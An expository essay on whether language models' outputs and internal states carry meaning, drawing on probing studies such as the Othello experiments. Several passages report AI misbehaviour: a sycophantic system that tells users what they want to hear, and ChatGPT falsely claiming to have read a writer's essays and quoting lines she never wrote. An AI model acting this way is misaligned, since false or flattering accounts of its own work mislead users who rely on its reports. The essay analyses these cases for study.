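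This is a problem for a common method in neuroscience and AI. To test whether two systems work alike, researchers often measure how similar each system's internal responses to different inputs are to one another, then compare the results between systems. One measure multiplies the hidden values for two inputs unit by unit and adds the products. For the inputs (3, 4) and (1, 0), this gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3 in network A and 7 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 7 in network B, although the two networks compute the same function. The measure can also miss a difference in function. If we change A's output weights to 1 and −1, A subtracts instead of adding, but its hidden values, and therefore the measured similarities, stay the same.

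Braun and colleagues then found that noise in the weights favours some inner arrangements over others. Suppose random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturb each output weight. On the input (3, 4), the average squared error in the output is 0.01 × (3² + 4²) = 0.25 for A, but 0.01 × (7² + 4²) = 0.65 for B. Noise in the inputs does not favour any arrangement, because its effect on the output depends only on the function that the network computes, and accuracy on new data does not favour any either.

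They proved that when noise affects both layers of weights, the linear networks that withstand it best all share a pattern of similarities, which the task determines. In the most robust networks for addition, each hidden unit carries some multiple of the sum and none carries the separate numbers. Weight noise also did more damage to most of the digit networks that the researchers had rearranged without changing their outputs.

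If a network's training favoured weights that resist noise, someone who sees only its outputs can use this result to infer something about its hidden layer from its task. But they also need to know how the network got its weights.

### The same skull drawn by two networks

The difference between A and B may seem trivial because both are so simple. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more striking example, comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and gives the point's colour. Running the network for every point produces the picture.

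The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from sets of fifteen variants. Nobody set out to make a skull, and the network's ancestors produced symmetrical shapes long before any produced a face. For the second network, the researchers kept the first one's layout but started with random weights, then adjusted them with a standard training method until its picture matched the first network's.

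Every hidden unit has a value at every point, so it can be displayed as a picture too. In the bred network, left-right symmetry is present from the early layers onward, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, most units show a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides do not match until the final layer.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always broke the symmetry and distorted the picture. They chose the most favorable examples from each network, and also published the full set. They reported similar results for two other pictures.

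Kumar and colleagues write that the bred network "knows" that the skull is symmetrical. The experiment shows that the bred network mostly uses the same weights for both halves of the picture, while the trained network produces the halves separately. That is a real difference in organisation, but it doesn't require anything in either network to be about skulls. They also argue that a network like the trained one would be worse at learning new things. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from changing the weights, not from teaching both networks a new picture.

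Kumar and colleagues use an example from language models to show how such a difference can go undetected when the answers are correct. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten every time. They take this as evidence that it used different methods for stationery and for birds. GPT-4 got both right, but they point out that it may have had either a single method for counting anything or separate methods that all worked.

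### The behaviourist's best reply

A behaviourist can answer that these pairs of systems only seem to have the same dispositions. The two skull networks respond differently when someone changes a weight, and networks A and B respond differently to both interference and training.

| What is done | Input | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4) | 7 | 7 |
| Set the first hidden unit to 0 | (3, 4) | 4 | 0 |
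| Set the second hidden unit to 0 | (3, 4) | 3 | 7 |
| Train for one step, then test | (1, 0) | 1.03 | 1.07 |

To explain the last row, suppose a trainer tells both networks that the right output for (3, 4) is now 8, so each has an error of 1. A standard learning rule adds to each output weight the product of 0.01, the error and the value of the hidden unit. A's output weights change from (1, 1) to (1.03, 1.04), and B's change from (1, 0) to (1.07, 0.04). On the input (1, 0), both networks have the hidden values 1 and 0, so A's output is now 1.03 and B's is 1.07. The networks agreed on every possible input before this step, but after training on the same example they disagree on a different input.

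This is a good reply, but interference and training support it to different degrees. Only someone who has identified the hidden units can set one of them to 0. If the system's response to that change counts as behaviour, facts about behaviour already include facts about inner organisation, and the behaviourist has little left to disagree with Block about.

Training is different because the examples and corrections come from outside, like a teacher's. People learn all their lives, so what a person would say after a correction is an ordinary disposition. Whether a network has such a disposition when its weights stay fixed during use depends on what we count as the system. It has a disposition to learn from the trainer only if we include its learning rule. If we do, A and B never had the same dispositions, and an observer could tell them apart without looking inside.

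Apparent learning does not distinguish Block's table from a person, however. The programmers could include conversations in which someone corrects the machine, and store the replies a person would give after learning from the corrections. For as long as the table lasted, the machine would seem to learn as well as anyone. To find out that it wasn't learning, one would have to open it up, or change a stored sentence and see how little else changed.

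## Whether a language model's outputs mean anything

The sentences in Block's table get their meaning from the programmers who stored them, but a language model can produce sentences that nobody has written before. We can ask whether such a sentence has its ordinary meaning, and separately whether the model means anything by it. These questions can have different answers, since the sentences in Block's table are meaningful English even though the table plausibly means nothing by them.

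Most of the recent debate is about whether the string of words a model outputs means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it doesn't. Most of their opponents answer that it means what it usually means, and that this doesn't require a mind to have produced it.

### The argument from intentions

The argument has two premises:

1. A string has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and beliefs, including an intention to express something by it.
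2. Language models have no such intentions and beliefs.

Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

An example with an ambiguous word supports the first premise. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, despite her hearers' interpretation.

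Pronouns raise the same problem. Most readers of "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" will suppose that Maya was wearing the glasses. But readers who know that Sita can see distant things only through her red glasses will suppose that Sita was. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct. If a chatbot outputs the sentences without any such intention, no fact settles who was wearing whose glasses.

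These cases alone would show only that some outputs lack a definite meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument with their example of "boot". They conclude that if an intention has to settle whether that word is Canadian or British English, every string needs an intention to connect it to a language.

However, they accept that Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians in Toronto if she has no reason to expect them to understand. So the setting and the audience already exclude most interpretations before anyone considers her intentions. It is not obvious why the setting and the audience could not also settle which of the remaining interpretations is correct when a string's producer has no intentions.

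### Testing whether models have implicit intentions

People rarely think about linguistic conventions when they talk, and small children could not state any, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes. An implicit belief about what words mean consists of what they call concepts, inner units that correspond to words and model what those words contribute to sentences. An implicit intention is a connection from such inner states to behaviour. For example, Sita has two concepts for the word "bat", one for the mammal and one for the sports equipment. If the mammal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to speak of a mammal.

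This makes the second premise a claim about a model's internal organisation. One can ask whether a model has different internal states for the two senses of "bat", and whether those states affect its outputs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a model does not have them, because it encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whatever the word means. That is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but later layers replace it with vectors that depend on the surrounding text, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*.

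Suppose, for illustration, that vectors contain only two numbers, one for connections with animals and one for connections with sport. Let "bat" start as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "baseball" as (0, 2). In an attention step, the model replaces the vector for "bat" with a weighted average of that vector and the vectors of other words in the text. The weights depend on dot products, which come from multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. The dot product of "bat" with itself is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and with "cave" it is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. The scores are equal, so each vector gets a weight of one half:

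- In "cave bat", the new vector for "bat" is ½(1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5).
- In "baseball bat", it is ½(1, 1) + ½(0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5).

Real models first transform the vectors in ways they have learned, and repeat the process through many layers. Training favors separating a word's senses, because a model that distinguishes the "racket" in tennis from the "racket" that is a noise will better predict whether "serve" or "din" comes next. Stone and Stojnić cite 2019 and 2021 studies of BERT, an early language model, as strong evidence that models do this. In the 2019 study, Andy Coenen and colleagues plotted BERT's later vectors for "die" in many sentences and found separate clusters for different senses of the word.

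This shows that models can tell the two uses of "bat" apart, but not that any of their vectors is about mammals. A vector might track only the kind of text in which a word occurs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye stress that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can also process protein sequences or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors marks them as encoding language. But nothing in a nerve cell's signals marks what they encode either, so this doesn't distinguish people from models.

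They also point out that models choose their output partly at random. All the sentences Sita might choose express the same belief, whereas a model asked the same question twice may give inconsistent answers. This is some evidence against a stable intention, but its strength depends on the case. When asked for the capital of Spain, a good model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, and an engineer can turn the randomness off.

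Their description of models as trained on purely textual data, and only to predict tokens "from start to finish", no longer fits current systems. Many models now also learn from images, and some learn from tasks with checkable results as well as from human ratings. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned partly from rewards for correct answers to maths problems and for code that passed tests. So it is too simple to say that any implicit beliefs such systems have concern only which tokens tend to occur together.

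Still, rewards do not obviously produce intentions to communicate. Stone and Stojnić imagine a sycophantic system. A user asks it whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P". The system answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It favours the word "yes", whatever the word conveys in context. They add that an intention normally commits an agent to a goal and limits what it goes on to consider, but a system can choose the highest-scoring text without such a commitment. They think that retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning make intentions harder to attribute, because they obscure how the system chooses. So they accept the second premise and reject the first.

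### Reference through a history of use

If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trail would not be about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare it with a text message from Luke, who had never heard of Peano until he read the same claim in a very short article. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. His message is still a false statement about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

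If a model trains on the same article, its word "Peano" comes from the same source as Luke's. Luke has no experience of Peano either, so the model's lack of it is no reason to deny that its word refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano, and they do not claim to have settled whether it does. They also leave aside whether the model itself refers to anyone.

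They end with the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to converse through a screen that shows only text. It seems right that Izzy's "Peano" would refer to Peano. But Izzy is a human who sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and presumably wants to get out. The example shows that contact through text can be enough for reference, but it doesn't show that a system without wants or intentions could refer.

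Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring to other people's use of a name takes an intention. They follow Kripke, who imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. The name would then refer to the aardvark, so a name's history is not enough to fix its reference. In their version of Luke's story, the speaker is called Lucy, and her intention can be implicit. She formed a concept of Peano by reading the page, and that concept now leads her to say his name.

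The aardvark example supports this reply less than it seems to. As Grindrod notes, Kripke introduced the requirement of an intention to deal with people who reuse an old name for something new. Perhaps a word keeps its meaning by default, and an intention is needed only to change it. Stone and Stojnić argue that the aardvark has a new name with the same spelling. Nobody can say "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" and mean the emperor in the first half and the aardvark in the second.

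Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a case in which a word's meaning comes from another speaker. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, without learning which kind of bat, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They accept that the earlier speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report, and that she may not know what she has reported. They consider such cases rare among people, but for a language model these cases might be normal.

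Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Mandelkern and Linzen. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that philosophers built human psychology into their theories of reference and should take it out. On their proposal, a name that a system uses can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text with that name is about a famous boxer, "Muhammad" in a message telling a bank customer his credit score would refer to the boxer, even if the customer is also called Muhammad. Context-dependent vectors weaken this objection, since a model can separate Muhammads as it separates the senses of "bat". But the customer may not appear in the training text, so the theory must allow the name to get its reference from the bank's records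 or the current conversation.

### Consumers of a language

Grindrod thinks that many philosophers have mistakenly applied theories of mental content, which explain how a brain state can be about something. Since the question is whether models use words meaningfully, Grindrod instead applies two theories of linguistic content, which explain how someone's words can be about something.

On Gareth Evans's account, a name belongs to a practice in which a community keeps information about the name's bearer. Producers know the bearer directly and can add information, while consumers only take up what others have supplied. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, so Grindrod has to drop that part of the theory.

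Consumers can affect a practice if there are enough of them. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If a community's use helps determine what its words mean, and people adopt the wording that models produce, models could eventually help change those meanings even if they have never meant anything themselves.

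Grindrod also uses Millikan's theory, in which words, like organs, have functions because of what their predecessors did. People keep using a word because doing so benefits both speakers and hearers, and a particular use of the word can have that function even if no thought accompanies it. An ant whose trail forms a word does this by accident, so the word's function doesn't help explain the trail. Grindrod argues that the function does help explain a language model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word.

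Grindrod denies that words produced by a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, have meaning. But it is hard to justify treating them differently from a language model's words. The bigram model also outputs "bread" after "baked" because people found those words useful, and in Millikan's theory, meaning depends on where a word came from, not on how deeply its producer has analysed the text. If the theory gives meaning to a language model's words, it probably gives meaning to the bigram model's words too.

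### Libraries and photocopiers

A photocopy of a book means what the book means, although the copier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald ask how much of a language model's output can have derivative meaning of this kind. They begin with a model that picks single words by how common they are. If it outputs "Shakespeare", the word can refer to Shakespeare, but if a few of its words happen to form a sentence, the sentence has no derivative meaning, because the process did not depend on how the words fit together. A large language model, by contrast, can write new sentences that have derivative meaning, because its output depends on whether a string is intelligible, that is, whether someone could understand it by the conventions of the language.

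Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its members wrote exactly the same texts as we do, a model trained on their writing would have the same weights as one trained on ours, as in the Twin Earth case. So the weights do not determine what the outputs mean, which Mandelkern and Linzen could accept. But the example does not show that the model is insensitive to whether strings are intelligible, because the same strings are intelligible in both languages. A better test would change which strings people can understand, for example by scrambling the training text, and the outputs would then change too.

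Names that a model makes up are harder to treat as copies. When a user asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe the person's life, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The details fit Robespierre, but nobody had used this name for him before, so its reference cannot come from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a reason to think the model intended to refer to him.

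Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who writes the same description while trying to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, and gets the facts wrong. In their view, the text is still about Robespierre, whatever the friend intended. But Luke's word refers to Peano even though his belief fits Gödel, so it is also natural to say that the friend has made false statements about Barras under an invented name. Stone and Stojnić need to explain why the facts that prompted a new name should determine its reference when its author had somebody else in mind.

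### Meaning through word selection

Stone and Stojnić think a good theory of human language already implies that chatbots' outputs are meaningful. They rely on a psychological account of how people produce words. A speaker begins with a message, and a concept in it activates an entry in a mental dictionary. Activation spreads to related entries, the most active entry is selected, and further processes turn it into sounds or letters. This process sometimes goes wrong. Someone trying to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and someone who knows that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". That second sentence is false, and the speaker would lose points for it in a quiz. The speaker didn't intend to use the word "rats", but still used it with its ordinary meaning.

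So which word a person has used depends on which entry the process selected, and the word's meaning depends on the chain of uses leading from that entry back to the word's origin. Stone and Stojnić think a language model also selects items it acquired from earlier uses, though by different means. They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

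Stone and Stojnić's account gives the verdict that Hattiangadi and Schoubye want about Sita. Her entry for the mammal was selected, so she used the word to mean the mammal, whatever her hearers thought. The two theories are closer than their conclusions suggest, since an implicit intention connects an inner state to an output, and a selected entry is an inner state that causes an output. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require the inner state to be a concept that already represents flying mammals, while Stone and Stojnić require only an entry with the right history.

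Stone and Stojnić explain what pronouns refer to by rules about how sentences connect. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz acted because of what Phil did, "him" is Phil. If the sentence draws a parallel between the tickling and the poking, "him" is Stanley. They argue that these are rules of English, not clues to what the speaker intends. People object to Andrew Kehler's example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" because they hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though it would make sense as a reference to Thatcher.

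The example is good evidence that a plausible intention cannot always override the structure of a sentence, but it doesn't explain what gives a sentence one structure instead of another. Someone who says that Liz poked him must be using either the causal structure or the parallel one, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the speaker's intention determines which. Stone and Stojnić could answer that the mechanism that produces the sentence determines it. For a chatbot, that answer depends on whether its activations distinguish the two structures, just as their account of "bat" depends on whether its activations distinguish the two senses.

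### Grounding and inference

Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could look up one unknown word after another without learning what any of them meant. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to present the grounding problem, which is how a machine's symbols could be about anything independently of how we interpret them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply the problem to the vectors in language models. They argue that only connecting a representation to the world solves it, because connecting a representation to senses and movements, other words, a conversation partner or a store of knowledge just links it to more representations.

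Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on images is neither enough to make a model's outputs meaningful nor necessary for it. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict how such recordings continue. The model's training data would be much richer than text, but it would still be learning to continue recordings that other beings made. Like Shea, they look instead for information about the world and a function that comes from selection or learning. Text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world, and training on human feedback might supply the function. If raters prefer true answers, training favours outputs that fit the facts, not just outputs that resemble earlier text.

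Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning can be what gives a model's outputs meaning, because it was a "relatively marginal" step and earlier models wrote impressive text without it. That judgement now looks dated, since DeepSeek reported in 2025 that training on rewards raised one model's score on a difficult maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. A better objection is that training on raters' preferences selects partly for agreement rather than truth. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that raters often prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user.

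Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language or know what they mean. Some philosophers who explain meaning by inference come closer to this claim. Ryan Simonelli argues in *Sapience without Sentience* that a system could in principle master a word's role in inference through training on text alone, and that anything that masters this role has the concept the word expresses.

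Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that following the right pattern is not enough to give even "and" its meaning. "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. An electrical circuit that switches on a light exactly when two switches are on has the same pattern, but it does not express "and". They conclude that a model's "and" means what ours does only if the strings on either side of it already express something. An inferentialist can reply that those strings also get their content from their places in the whole pattern. A model uses "and" alongside thousands of other words whose uses depend on one another, and the circuit has nothing comparable.

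Brandom's version of inferentialism requires a speaker to take on commitments and keep track of other people's, which he calls scorekeeping. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a model's outputs can prompt people to keep score without the model keeping score itself, a difference it calls structural. Chatbots often retract a claim when a user objects, which looks like scorekeeping, but Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that chatbots frequently abandon correct answers too. A competent scorekeeper would defend a claim it was entitled to. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) locates meaning and truth in the exchange between a model and its user. It also notes a tension with Brandom's view, because he treats whole propositions as basic and models work with smaller units.

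### Chisholm's side and Sellars's side

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's disagreement with Stone and Stojnić resembles a continuation of the letters between Chisholm and Sellars, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not present it that way. Chisholm held that words get their aboutness from thoughts, and Sellars held that one can explain a word's meaning by its role in a public language. The table compares the other positions with Chisholm's and Sellars's in the same way.

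| Position | Closer to | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Chisholm | They explain implicit intentions by inner connections, while Chisholm left his basic intentional notions undefined |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Chisholm | They take invented names as a reason to attribute intentions to models |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Chisholm | They explain the content of inner states by causes and history |
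| Stone and Stojnić | Sellars | They ask much less of a producer of meaningful words |
| Simonelli and Brandom | Sellars | Simonelli applies to machines what Sellars said about people |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Neither | A word's history matters more than either its role or the speaker's thoughts |
| Grindrod | Neither | Millikan explains both words and thoughts by their functions |

Cappelen and Dever are hard to classify because their view has changed. In 2021, their account of what makes a machine's outputs meaningful required only causes. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. They now connect meaningful speech with thought, as Chisholm did, and attribute both to a machine.

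Sellars's difference from Stone and Stojnić matters most for the question about the system. Stone and Stojnić describe a program that retrieves passages from a collection of texts and joins them using simple paraphrasing rules. They call this process mindless but count its output as meaningful English. Sellars wanted meaningful speech to differ from a parrot's, so he would have asked whether the program goes on to draw the right conclusions and act on them. A model that handles only text lacks the moves he described from perception to words and from words to action, though a model that takes in camera images and operates tools has something like them.

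### What a meaningful output shows about its producer

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it links to her work, and it produced warm praise. When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it output "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had not written. According to Stone and Stojnić, it had not retrieved the essays.

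They use the case to argue that critics of chatbots need the outputs to be meaningful, because a string without meaning cannot be false and so can't misinform anyone about whether a program has read an essay. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that Guinzburg gave the string an "ersatz" meaning by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it, and that this could mislead her even if the string had no meaning of its own. That answer explains why she was misled, but it fits less well with the ordinary judgement that the sentence on her screen was false, however she interpreted it.

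Even if the sentence was false, ChatGPT didn't necessarily lie. Lying requires saying something one believes to be false, and a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without its producer believing or disbelieving it. Stone and Stojnić imagine the same dialogue coming from a crowd of fast human workers, the program that pastes passages together, or a neural network. They hold that the words mean the same in all three cases. A meaningful output therefore shows that its producer is connected with people who use the language and selects words in a way that depends on that connection, but not that the producer has beliefs, understands the words or intends to inform anyone.

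Cappelen and Dever think long conversations show more, because the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but not with ChatGPT. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that accuracy can decline over long conversations. They add that even a consistent performance would not prove the impression correct, since better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Guinzburg's transcript has the same limitation, since it shows that ChatGPT produced a false sentence about reading her essays, but not whether anything in its activations represented that sentence as false.

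## Finding content in a model's internal states

To find out what a model's activations represent, researchers usually first train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. They then change the activations and check whether the model's outputs change as they should if the activations represented that property.

The simplified vectors for "bat" illustrate both steps. The vector was (1.5, 0.5) in "cave bat" and (0.5, 1.5) in "baseball bat". A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1 and −1, it gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the animal and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 for the baseball bat, so the sign of the result separates the two senses. To test whether the model uses this difference, a researcher could subtract (1, −1) from the vector for the animal, which turns it into (0.5, 1.5). If the model does use the difference, it should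 then continue a text about a cave as if the bat were made of wood.

### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and a disc may change colour many times during a game.

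Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The model had not simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opens on one particular square, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

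They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, but nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. For the second step, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

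Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work on the same network if they sort discs into "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported similar evidence from seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2.

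A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the network if the property is easy to predict from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measured how accurate a classifier could be without the network. A classifier that uses which player placed each disc, but doesn't compute which discs changed colour, gets 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white gets only 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. But for "mine" and "yours", the classifier gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%. A linear probe is too simple to compute the colour changes itself, so the network must have computed most of them.

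### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when activations represent a property of a model's input. The first of her three conditions is that they carry information about it. One measure is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is how uncertain one is about the property Z beforehand, and H(Z | h) is how uncertain one remains after learning the activations h. A probe's expected loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). A successful probe therefore guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information. This is less strict than Dretske's definition, which requires certainty. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that looser notions of information could allow a more direct link between information and representation.

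The second condition is that the system uses the information to perform its task. The hidden unit with an output weight of 0 in the second adding network carries information but fails this condition. Harding proposes to test for use by reducing the information about one property, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system performs worse. This is hard because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so the intervention has to reduce it for every probe that might plausibly resemble what they do. The intervention may also damage information about other properties, which the same activations carry.

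The Othello interventions are good evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board, because they made it predict the moves that would be legal with one disc changed. Random damage would cause errors, but it would be unlikely to produce those predictions.

Harding's third condition is that the activations could misrepresent the property. A representation is incorrect, roughly, if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. In the interventions, when the moves so far imply that a disc is white but the altered activations correspond to a black one, the network predicts moves that would be legal only if the disc were black. Errors that occur without interference would be even better evidence. Another version of the network was trained on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. One could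 check whether the probe finds a mistaken board in those cases, and whether the predicted move would be legal on that board.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition but drops misrepresentation as a test. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. The Othello case passes with or without the misrepresentation test.

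The same paper's more important objection is that Harding makes representation relative to a task that the researcher specifies. She does this to avoid the question of how a model's states could be about the world at all. Her conditions therefore leave open what the Othello states are about. The computer that generated the random games never moved any discs. The states track a position that the rules of the game determine from the list of moves. If training gave the states a function, as Shea's theory allows, it was to help predict how such lists continue.

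The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello results as evidence that language models build models of the world, and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand it. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the experiments show more than a correlation that only a researcher could use, and Ng's claim about understanding holds within a given domain if "understanding" just means using such a representation there. But the paper warns against reading more into the word. A system can reason well with a map it has acquired and still be unable to make a new one, much as a tourist can follow a street plan without being able to survey a city.

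### What a belief would require

A model can represent a board without believing anything about it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for belief inside models because the usual ways of measuring it don't work on them. For example, offering people bets can show how confident they are, but this doesn't work on a model because it can't collect winnings. The paper proposes four standards for belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

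The first is accuracy. The representation should mostly be right about matters on which the model can be expected to have true beliefs, a requirement that resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Accuracy is not enough, however. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

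The second standard, coherence, covers such cases. If a state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change how it is marked. Researchers can test for coherence even when they do not know the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the state should mark only one of the two as true. Coherence is not enough either, because other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, are also roughly coherent.

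Uniformity requires one way of reading the activations to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the convenience of whoever does the reading. The last standard, use, is harder to test for beliefs than for Othello boards, because a model with the goal of informing and one with the goal of misleading would use the same true belief in opposite ways.

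In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein found weak evidence against uniformity. Garg's results are more favourable, at least for simple statements. Garg rechecked the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. On sentences comparing two numbers, a classifier that saw only the wording was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a high probe score on those sentences is little evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording. But when Garg trained that classifier on the number sentences and tested it on sentences about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%. The published probes reached 97% on the same test, so they detect something that both kinds of sentences share and that does not depend on the wording. By contrast, probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education or social status were no more accurate than classifiers that saw only the wording of the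 conversation.

The Othello network does well on accuracy. Whether it is uniform depends on how one describes the discs. One way of decoding is enough to read them as "mine" and "yours", but reading them as black and white requires reversing the decoding at every turn, which Herrmann and Levinstein would count as a second way.

It also does well on use, since changing the board state changed the predicted moves, even late in a game. But Nanda and colleagues found that at that stage the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, so it may combine the board with some shortcut.

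The evidence is weakest on coherence. Someone who believes that a square is empty can also believe that it is empty or black, but none of these experiments looked for states corresponding to such combinations. So there is good evidence that the network represents the board, but little that it has anything like beliefs about it.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models contain more factual information than appears in their outputs. For each question, the paper pairs every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If a question has one correct answer and four incorrect ones, a scoring method that ranks the correct answer above two of the incorrect ones gets 2/4, and one that ranks it first gets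 4/4.

The researchers compared two kinds of score. External scores used only the probabilities that the model gave to words, such as the probability of producing an answer, or of producing "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. The researchers tested three models, each with seven to nine billion weights, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model.

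The internal score measured more knowledge than any external one in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

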